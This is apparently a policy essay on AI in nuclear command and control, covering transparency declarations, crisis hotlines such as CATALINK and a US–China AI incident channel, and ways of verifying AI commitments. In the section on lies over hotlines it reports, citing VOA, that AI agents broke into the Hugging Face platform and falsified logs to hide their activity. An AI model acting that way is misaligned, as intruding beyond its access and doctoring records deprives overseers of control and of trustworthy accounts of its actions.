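An empty version of the same declaration might read: "We use AI responsibly and maintain appropriate human control in accordance with national policy." No official could break this promise, because it defines none of its terms and sets no review date. A precise declaration can also be empty if it rules out only what nobody was planning to do. AI Frontiers makes this criticism of the Biden–Xi statement.

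A declaration about AI should persuade a rival only to the extent that a state with something to hide would avoid making it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state keeps AI out of a certain function. States that do so would publish a vague declaration 90% of the time, and states that don't would publish it 80% of the time, since they would risk nothing by doing so. After reading the declaration, the rival should raise its estimate only to 53%. Now suppose that the declaration names the function and the testing authority, and promises notice of any change. Officials, legislators or engineers could expose a lie, so only 20% of the states that use AI in that function would publish it. If 90% of the states that keep AI out would still publish it, the rival's estimate should rise to 82%.

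### Reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is protection from hackers. Some governments also think that uncertainty strengthens deterrence. An enemy may hesitate to strike first if it doesn't know how quickly a state can detect an attack, or what happens if that state's leaders are killed. Secrecy can deter an attack in this way, but the same uncertainty leads planners to assume the worst, and a state can't control which effect its secrecy will have.

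China has long argued that transparency favours the stronger side. A state with few weapons relies on its enemy not knowing where they are or how well they are protected, whereas a state with many can describe them with less risk and may even deter an enemy by doing so. If a disclosure helped an attacker find and destroy 20 launchers, a state with 50 would lose 40% of its launchers, while a state with 800 would lose 2.5%. The stronger state usually has more satellites and analysts too, so it can learn more from each published detail.

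This argument is convincing for numbers, locations and readiness. It is less convincing for who judges whether an attack is under way, because knowing that doesn't help an attacker find a missile. But AI gives the argument a new form. A state with weaker technology that says it keeps AI out of a function may reveal that it has no such software, whereas if the United States says so, others will assume that it could have used AI and chose not to. Smaller nuclear powers could fairly ask for declarations that cover only the rules for using AI, not how much of it they have.

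The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that China gave the United States and other countries advance notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026, but has rejected calls for new agreements that would require such notice. China seems more willing to disclose information by choice than under an obligation, so a first request should ask for a voluntary statement about how it uses AI.

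Secrecy can also hide gaps in a government's knowledge of its own AI. Shanahan points out that few studies assess AI across the whole nuclear enterprise, and a government with hundreds of connected systems may not know where all its AI is. If it published a list of functions that exclude AI before taking an inventory of the AI it uses, it could unintentionally mislead other states.

### Did past disclosures change behaviour?

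China and then Russia have followed the United States in making statements about human control. War on the Rocks calls China's move a valuable first step. On 19 October 2026 India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. India had not taken a clear public position before.

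The order of events suggests that one public promise makes the next easier to request, but it doesn't show that any state has changed its systems. No government is known to have removed or cancelled an AI tool because of another government's disclosures. The United States has repeated its promise while adopting AI more widely at Strategic Command.

China's notices of its missile tests had a more practical effect, since a government that knows about a test beforehand is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But other states learn little about long-term intentions from notice of a single test. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the July 2026 test highlighted continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

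The most encouraging precedent is a statement of principle from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which eliminated one class of missiles and cut long-range forces. But the treaties also followed years of negotiation and a great improvement in relations, so nobody can say how much the declaration contributed. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable for the dialogue.

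The United States accuses China of conducting a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, in breach of the ban on testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, and senior Chinese officials then denied making the proposal. If officials publicly dispute even who offered what, an unverified declaration about software won't settle a serious accusation. It is more likely to ease fears that come from ignorance than to change a belief that the other side is lying.

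### Regular reports to an expert body

A single declaration soon goes out of date, and other states can't question its author. In July 2026, Kimball proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a multinational expert body, such as a standing group of governmental experts. The states would describe their AI tools in nuclear command and what they do to reduce the risks, and the group would consider whether further limits were necessary. Kimball added in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), that military officials should write the reports and that independent auditors should check whether the armed forces follow best practice.

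The nuclear powers will probably send the body less information if states without nuclear weapons take part, but without those states the reports will do little to answer the complaint that nuclear powers account only to each other. It could help to write two versions of each report, a short public one for all governments and a confidential one for the other nuclear-armed states. Governments would still need to agree on what auditors may see, which is much harder to negotiate than reports.

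Isabelle Williams's white paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026), suggests an easier first step. A government without nuclear weapons would pay a non-governmental organisation to collect public information on how nuclear-armed states manage the risks of new technologies. Experts would turn the findings into a voluntary reporting template. The five nuclear-weapon states would be the first to report, through briefings, informal talks and events alongside UN meetings. The reports would describe processes, such as who assesses a risk and who approves a system, rather than the systems themselves.

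This plan has the practical advantage that its first step doesn't need a nuclear power's permission. A published comparison would show which governments had explained their procedures and which had not. But it might make a secretive state with careful procedures look worse than a less careful one with an attractive policy document. The template should therefore call for facts that a legislature could confirm, such as the date of the last independent review. Williams also proposes training diplomats in AI, which would help them ask useful questions about the answers.

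UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 already makes a similar request. It invites states to tell relevant forums voluntarily about their measures for keeping people in control and how they carry out those measures, taking national security into account. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, so those states can easily ignore the invitation.

### Where to hold the discussion

States already have several forums for comparing their uses of AI, but none combines the right members with a clear task and a willingness to publish results.

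| Forum | Who takes part | Task | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations of the five nuclear-weapon states | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Informal talks on nuclear doctrines and postures | Met in October 2026, with no published outcome |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, 2026 | Parties to the treaty, including the five | Review how states carry out the treaty | No agreed document, and no action on AI |
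| Exchanges under General Assembly resolution 80/58 | All UN members | Share views on military AI | Inconclusive, according to Kimball |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain | Governments that choose to attend | Develop voluntary principles | Useful work, with little support from China, Russia or the United States |
| Expert dialogues | Researchers, former officials and sometimes serving ones | Explore ideas without committing governments | Proposals and shared terms |

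The five states have held their consultations since 2010, though infrequently and never among heads of government. Their officials met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. They didn't publicise the meeting, and the Arms Control Association learned of it from diplomats who asked not to be named. France, which chairs the process, had announced an agenda in April that included reducing strategic risks, the test ban and an end to producing nuclear material for weapons. The agenda didn't mention AI, although strategic risks could cover it.

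Officials can describe a safeguard more freely in private talks with four other governments than in public. But if nobody announces the topics, other states can't tell whether the five discussed AI. The chair could publish a list of subjects and any agreed definitions without revealing anyone's secrets.

The treaty conference had a larger audience but a worse result. In January 2026, *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026) called on the parties, whose debates had become stagnant, to take up new technologies. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, organised an expert event on AI and the treaty, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, before the conference. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

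The conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. According to Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states had removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. Each of them can block the outcome, so the conference is a poor place to demand disclosure. It also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

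Resolution 80/58 avoids that veto because the General Assembly decides by majority vote. The resolution, adopted by 167 votes to 5, set up informal exchanges in Geneva about military AI as a whole. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as opponents. China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom neither opposed it nor abstained, so the exchanges could at least bring together five of the nine nuclear-armed states. But the subject is so broad that participants can easily neglect AI in nuclear command.

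The United States has moved away from the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee as a forum for military AI. When the committee approved its first resolution on the subject in 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States joined them in opposition a year later. In the committee's autumn 2026 debate, it argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

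The same autumn session showed that a majority can achieve little against the nuclear powers. On 27 October the committee adopted a Japanese resolution that calls on the nuclear-weapon states to carry out their disarmament obligations. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* gives the vote as 150 to 7, with China and Russia against and the United States and France among the 25 that abstained. Resolution 80/23 had also put AI in nuclear command on the committee's agenda. India's statement, which didn't depend on a majority, is the most useful result reported so far.

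Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have followed a similar course. Around 100 countries backed regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. A week-long UN conference in November 2026 ended with a weakened promise of further discussions on new rules within two years, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). A nuclear disclosure scheme that needed a binding treaty first could face the same delay.

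The summits on responsible military AI met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, and the next is due in Nairobi in April 2027. They cover everything from AI safety to autonomous weapons, which leaves little room for nuclear command. They may be most useful for involving states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One such state, Pakistan, has already endorsed one of the summits' documents. If a reporting template were presented in Nairobi, Pakistan could use it to explain what its endorsement means in practice.

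Expert dialogues can draft that template before governments are ready to negotiate. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, started a project in November 2026 to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. The centre thinks cooperation may be easier on AI in nuclear systems than on other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. That is plausible, since several rivals have already endorsed human control. But the treaty conference shows that good expert preparation doesn't guarantee a place on governments' agendas.

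The five states' consultations are the best place for a first exchange, because they bring together the United States, China and Russia and don't require anyone to publish a secret. France could ask each participant to define "nuclear command" and name the functions it reserves for people. Willing states could then publish their answers and present them at the General Assembly, where India, Pakistan and others could respond with their own.

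## Keeping communication open in a crisis

A leader can learn from a published declaration how a rival's AI is supposed to work. But when a screen shows missiles in the air, the leader needs to know what is happening at that moment, and the rival's government may be the only one that can explain it.

If a state's AI-assisted warning system reports an attack, its leader may want to ask the other side what it is doing. If a state's AI-enabled weapon does something nobody ordered, its government may want to explain before the victim retaliates. In either case, the government needs a working link, a way to prove who sent the message, and someone at the other end who answers and can speak for the other government.

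The answer may be hard to use, because an innocent government and an attacker would both reply "We have not launched anything". The reply is more convincing if the other side can check it. For example, a government could say where its test missile will land, or order its bombers to turn back while the other side watches on radar.

### Existing lines and how they have failed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. It carried written text instead of speech, which gave translators time and left both sides with an exact record. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading there to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have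 thought the United States was joining the war.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union already covers some of the nuclear risks of AI. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or of apparent interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whether the cause is a person, a broken chip or an AI model. Since 1988, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow have handled routine notices, such as those for missile tests. They still work when relations are bad, as in November 2024, when Russia gave Washington about 30 minutes' notice before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.

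Other rivals have weaker arrangements, and even the American and Russian ones are incomplete.

| States | Main links | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Leaders' line since 1963; risk reduction centres since 1988 | A joint centre for sharing warning data, agreed in 2000, never opened |
| United States and China | Leaders' line since 1998; defence line since 2008 | China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon |
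| India and Pakistan | Line between the heads of military operations since 1971 | India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and took two days to explain publicly |
| North and South Korea | Military and liaison lines | North Korea stopped answering in April 2023 |

In three of these four cases the equipment was not the problem. Chinese officials have argued that crisis lines make American forces feel safer operating near China's coast, and so encourage the behaviour that causes crises. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. But a line that fails in one crisis can still work in another. In May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations used their line to agree a ceasefire.

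A government can also receive a notice and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

Most of the 36 pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states have no publicly known communication line for a nuclear crisis, and no single network connects all nine. For example, North Korea's leader has no known permanent line to the American president.

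### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the 2026 survey of American practitioners, has proposed CATALINK, a network that all nine nuclear-armed states could join. Each government would have a simple device for sending and receiving short encrypted messages. A separate network would carry them by several routes, including different radio frequencies, so a message could still get through if an attack destroyed one route.

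The device is simple for security reasons. A smartphone runs millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any of them might let a spy in, but a device that only handles short messages needs far less code. The institute also wants to publish the hardware and software designs so that Russian and Chinese engineers can check for hidden access themselves, because no government would trust a rival's device that it couldn't inspect.

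Digital signatures could show where each message came from. A device uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the text, and the other members use a matching public key to check it. If anyone changes a single word, the check fails. But a valid signature only proves which key signed the message, not that the leader approved it or that it is true. A government could require two officials to authorise each message, and would need a practised way to cancel a stolen key.

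A network has an advantage over separate lines when a crisis involves more than two states. If an Indian missile went off course, India could send Pakistan, China and the United States the same explanation at the same time. But limiting membership to nuclear-armed states would create two problems. Israel could hardly join, because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and North Korea might present its membership as recognition of its arsenal, which other governments want to avoid. Opening the network to any state that could be drawn into a nuclear crisis would ease both problems and let in states such as Ukraine, whose drones have hit Russian warning radars.

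CATALINK is still in development, and no nuclear-armed state has publicly agreed to use it. Building the devices is easier than getting states to adopt them. In the 2024 forecasts, experts expected a crisis network to have the largest effect of the six policies but gave it only a 15% chance of adoption.

### The US–China channel of 2026

China and the United States have begun exploring a narrower hotline for AI incidents. At talks near San Francisco in 2023, President Xi and his foreign minister appeared to support a "red phone" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But when a large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls. By May 2026, both governments were worried about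 Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials were quietly exploring the hotline again.

The agreement came out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set up the dialogue and held its first session during consultations on 20–23 September. After Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council used nearly identical sentences but wrote "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).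 Neither text defines "incident", which matters more than the choice of name.

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing said it would be in November, but it is unclear whether it happened. On 10 November, Bessent still described the alert channel as something the dialogue would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Trump said on 20 November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue itself, but neither government is known to have published a result.

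Neither the published sentences nor the examples Bessent gave in September mention nuclear systems. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists those examples as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. That would presumably cover nuclear decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

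Nuclear risk is covered by a separate dialogue, which Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full, mentions neither AI nor hotlines, though Xi called at the meeting for open channels and mechanisms to manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Washington and Beijing had also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI fault in a warning system could therefore go unreported, because three sets of officials might each expect another to make the call. Washington and Beijing could prevent this by stating that incidents affecting early warning or nuclear command count as AI incidents, and that whoever learns of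 one must alert the military line too.

### From detection to reply

Suppose State A has a drone that uses AI to choose targets. During a conventional conflict, it leaves its assigned area and hits one of State B's early-warning radars, though nobody in State A ordered this. State B's leader sees that a radar has stopped working, which might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The times in the table are invented.

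| Step | Minutes | How it could break down |
|---|---|---|
| State A's operators notice that the drone is off course | 2 | They lose contact with it, or its software reports the wrong position |
| A duty officer confirms what happened | 3 | The officer blames enemy jamming and waits |
| A senior official approves a message | 5 | The official fears blame, or doubts that this counts as an incident |
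| Staff write, translate and send it | 3 | The translation makes an accident sound like a threat |
| State B checks the sender and tells its leader | 3 | The message reaches a ministry that has no contact with the warning crews |
| State B compares the message with its sensors and replies | 4 | The radar that could have confirmed it is the one the drone destroyed |

The message reaches State B's leader after 16 minutes, and the whole exchange takes 20. An American president might have about ten minutes to decide after a warning of intercontinental missiles, so State B could have acted before it heard anything. If State A lets its duty officer send a prepared text without further approval, the third step disappears and the fourth might take one minute. The leader then has the message after nine minutes. It could read:

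> At 14:07 UTC one of our drones struck your radar at [location]. We did not order this strike. We have grounded all drones of this type and you should see them returning to base. We do not yet know the cause. We will write again at 14:30, or earlier if you ask.

This gives State B something to check and tells it when to expect more information, without revealing how the drone works. Admitting that the cause is unknown also keeps State A from losing credibility over a wrong first guess. State B should at least confirm that a person has read the message, even if its leader needs longer to respond.

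When an incident starts in a company, the process begins even further from the leader. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need technical staff to run the channel and an agreed threshold for telling the other country. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

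The threshold for reporting an event needs to be high enough that staff don't miss an important notice among many others, but low enough that officials don't lose time arguing over whether an event qualifies. An intrusion into a nuclear network should qualify however little damage it does. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, raises two more questions that the governments have yet to settle: how soon a state must report, and what happens if it doesn't.

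### Silence, lies and forged messages

Better equipment does little if nobody answers the line. Suppose a link has a 95% chance of working in a crisis, the receiving staff have a 90% chance of authenticating the message in time, and their government has a 50% chance of replying. The chance of a useful exchange is then 43%. A perfect link would raise it only to 45%, but a government that replied 80% of the time would raise it to 68%. For China and the United States, which already have lines, regular practice is therefore more useful than new hardware. Daily test messages would also make silence easier to interpret, because a line that worked in yesterday's test is less likely to be broken today.

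An attacker could use the line to lie, calling the first wave of a real attack an accident and asking the victim to wait. AI makes this excuse more plausible because software does sometimes act against its makers' wishes, and an outsider can rarely prove why. Computer records may not settle the matter. VOA reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a similar breach was not a deliberate attack.

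A leader should treat a rival's explanation as a reason to check the evidence again, and keep forces protected while doing so. Secure forces give a state more time to decide. A hotline can't replace them, but it gives the state a better chance of using that time well.

Forgery predates AI, but AI has made it easier. In November 2008, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its forces on alert. In 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender. In 2025, someone used an AI-generated voice to impersonate the US Secretary of State in messages to several foreign ministers. None of these messages came through a secure line between leaders, and a good line would have let Pakistan's president check the call within minutes.

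Convincing fakes also make real messages easier to dismiss. If a leader goes on television to say that a missile launch was a mistake, the other side may suspect a forgery. Nuclear-armed states could agree in advance that no call, recording or video counts as an official message about nuclear forces until the sender confirms it over the authenticated line. Text suits this better than voice because staff check a signature instead of judging whether someone sounds genuine. The rule would have less effect on soldiers or voters who had already seen a fake video, and their anger could still push a leader towards war.

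A crisis line would be worth building even if AI never entered nuclear command, because most of what it offers would help just as much after an accidental missile launch or a naval collision. Stronger authentication is also an old need, but forged voices make it more urgent. AI creates a need for an agreed definition of an AI incident, a duty on companies to report one, and engineers on both sides who can discuss how to stop the software. These engineers could also warn a rival about a flaw in a model that both countries use, which would be hard to explain over a line between two leaders.

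## Checking that states keep their commitments

A promise about software is much harder to check than a rival's message in a crisis, which a leader can compare with what radars and satellites show. An engineer can copy a program in seconds, hide the copy on an ordinary computer and replace the inspected version once the inspectors have gone. Inspectors who find no AI in a command post therefore can't rule out that it will be in use there the next day.

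More frequent and thorough inspections would help, but no nuclear-armed state will let a rival inspect its command system closely enough to be sure where it uses AI, because that knowledge would also help an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that other countries' nuclear weapons are under human control.

### Lin's case against verification

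In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford University, concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", even with highly intrusive inspections. His argument has five premises:

1. A state will give up AI that threatens its rivals' nuclear forces only if they do the same, so each has to know what the others are doing.
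2. Past nuclear arms control generally limited things that other states could see, such as missile tests and the construction of silos and submarines.
3. Most AI development is civilian and takes place indoors, where satellites can't observe it.
4. Inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing unless they see the code it is running.
5. A determined cheat could easily disguise what that code is for.

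Lin adds that states would give up AI that might be quite useful to them. He advises governments to reduce the risks of their own AI through self-restraint rather than rely on such agreements.

His point about code applies even more strongly to trained models, because people generally can't follow their reasoning. Inspectors could obtain a complete copy of a warning model and still not know how it would behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that techniques for interpreting models can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

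Small AI systems are easier to hide indoors than large ones. A cluster of thousands of chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity, which satellites can detect. But software that classifies missile tracks might run on a few servers.

Lin concludes more than his premises support. If inspectors can't tell what code does, they can't check limits on what it does, such as a promise not to use AI to track submarines. But they may still be able to check whether a cable connects two rooms, or whether a crew can work with the AI switched off.

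He also asks for "high-confidence verification", but governments choose how much confidence they need. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

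### What missile inspectors could count

Earlier treaties dealt with objects that were easier to find. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* describes how that treaty and New START relied on satellite images, inspections and exchanges of missile data. New START inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

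Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could also check for a banned missile with one measurement that revealed little else. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the banned SS-20 missile looked identical to the permitted SS-25 from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. Permitted and forbidden software don't differ in this way, since both can run on the same computer and use about the same amount of power.

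The freeze on strategic launchers that Kimball proposes would be much easier to check than a limit on AI, even without inspectors. Analysts can count silos and bombers in images, using AI to help them search, and can usually tell how many launch tubes a submarine has from its class. Nobody would have to find out whether a silo contains a missile, because the freeze covers launchers. This would help in checking China, whose estimated 550 launchers include empty silos.

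Truck-mounted launchers are harder to count because they move and can be hidden in tunnels. The INF Treaty reduced a similar problem by stationing American inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Without such access, China might hide 20 extra launchers, but that would add less than 4% to its total and barely change the military balance. Satellites can't show how many warheads each missile carries, so a freeze without inspections would leave that number unchecked.

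A state usually has to hide many missiles to gain much from cheating, whereas a single copy of forbidden software may be enough. Inspectors can also easily miss undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) reports that early safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Other states discovered the weapons programmes involved, or the governments running them abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. A computer is easier to hide than a reactor and takes far less time to set up.

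Biology may be a closer comparison for AI than missiles. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and defensive research. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to check, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

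### Evidence a state could offer

A state could still offer several kinds of evidence about how it uses AI. Each would leave a way to cheat and might reveal something useful to an enemy.

| Evidence | What it would prove | What a cheat could still do | Secret it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Official rules reserve certain decisions for people | Keep different rules for wartime | The sequence of an alert and where it is slow |
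| Staff rosters and interviews | Enough trained people are on duty to work without AI | Tell them to approve whatever the software proposes | Names of people whom spies could recruit or threaten |
| Observed exercises | Crews can do the job with the AI switched off | Stage the exercise and work differently the next day | Reaction times and weak points in training |
| Physical separation | The inspected machines have no outgoing link to the launch network | Add a link later, or use another machine | The location of equipment and cables |
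| Demonstrations on agreed hardware | One copy of the software behaves as described in the tests shown | Run another copy in service | What the software can and can't detect |
| Tamper-evident records | Nobody has changed the records since the state deposited them | Write false records from the start, or leave events out | How active the system is, and when |

Staff rosters can show whether a state has enough officers to keep its commitments. Keeping two officers on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, so a post needs at least nine people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and training. If a state says that two officers assess every warning but employs only four, its claim is false. A full roster doesn't prove that the officers use their own judgment, but an exercise with deliberately wrong AI advice might give some indication of whether they do.

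Both states have to trust the computer used for a demonstration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable adversary who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. The host could instead provide several identical machines, which would have to contain nothing secret. The visitors would pick one at random for the demonstration and take another home to dismantle, so the host could not be sure that a doctored machine would escape examination.

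Tamper-evident records rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A state could give its rival the hash of each day's log. If the rival later questioned an entry, the state would show that day's log in a secure room, and inspectors would recalculate the hash to check that it matched. If entries were short and predictable, the rival could guess them and test each guess, so engineers would have to add random data before calculating the hash. The state should also send one hash every day, even when nothing happened, because extra hashes could reveal an alert.

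### A worked example

A state that promises that "no AI component can transmit a launch order" would first have to define its terms. "AI component" could mean any machine running software trained on data, and "transmit" could include creating, changing or forwarding an order. These definitions would rule out AI that routes messages on the launch network, so a state that wants such software would have to make a weaker promise.

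A claim about machines and connections also avoids some disputed terms. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Russia objects to terms such as "explainability" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly.

As evidence, the state declares that it uses AI for early warning in 12 rooms. It provides a diagram of every connection into or out of them, but not of the launch network. Each room sends its results to a display through a one-way link, an optical fibre with a transmitter at the AI end and only a receiver at the other. An officer reads the display and enters any order on a separate machine. The state also deposits hashes of its maintenance records.

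The inspection could run as follows:

1. The inspectors choose three rooms on arrival, so the hosts have little time to prepare.
2. The hosts turn off the screens and cover the equipment that isn't part of the claim.
3. The inspectors trace each cable to the edge of the room, search for radio transmitters and test that the fibre carries signals in only one direction.
4. They put numbered seals on the cabinets and connections, and photograph them.
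5. They compare the maintenance records with the hashes and look for new equipment.
6. They return at short notice and check the seals.

If one of the 12 rooms has a forbidden link, one visit has a 25% chance of including it. Four visits, each with a new random choice of rooms, raise the chance to 68% if the link stays in place. But a cheat could leave the cable unplugged until a crisis. The inspectors might find a broken seal later, but that would be too late to prevent a launch.

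There could also be a thirteenth room. Because the inspectors never see the launch network, they can't rule out AI inside it. They have therefore checked less than the state claimed. They know only that they could find no outgoing connection from the chosen rooms to the launch network on the day of the visit.

The inspection would still be useful, because a state that wanted to cheat would have to build a second system or prepare a hidden link, and keep the engineers and crews quiet. An honest state would also get a regular check of its own equipment, which might reveal a connection that a contractor had added by mistake. But a rival should not relax its own defences because of the inspection, and neither side would learn from it whether an officer simply copies the AI's advice into the other machine.

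### Research on verifying AI agreements

Most of the recent research concerns the largest civilian AI systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide verification into checking what a state declares and making sure that it hasn't hidden anything. They propose six layers: security features in chips, taps on the networks between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

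Few of these layers suit a small military system. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. They expect power sensors to miss small deployments, which could fall within the margin of error, and they think methods that rely on staff would be weak where only a few people need to know. Chip security and network taps might work at a small scale, but both still have major unsolved engineering problems.

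Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that calculates hashes of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Optical splitters let the inspected party see exactly what the inspector receives, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. The splitters could also work well at a nuclear command post, because the post could show its own security officers that it was releasing only hashes. Those officers would probably still refuse a permanent cable to a rival, but they might accept a disk or a printed list of hashes.

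The sampling method works poorly for detecting forbidden launch orders. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a party that misreports 0.1% of its records. But a forbidden launch order might be one message in a million, and the same number of checks would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. A one-way link is better because it prevents the message from leaving, while an audit can only find it afterward.

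Zero-knowledge proofs let a computer prove that it carried out a specified calculation without revealing private data. A state could use one to show that an approved model had produced a certain warning from secret radar data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but that producing one takes a lot of computation. This might be acceptable for a review of last month's records, but not for a live warning. The proof also couldn't show that officers had used the warning, or that no other program was running.

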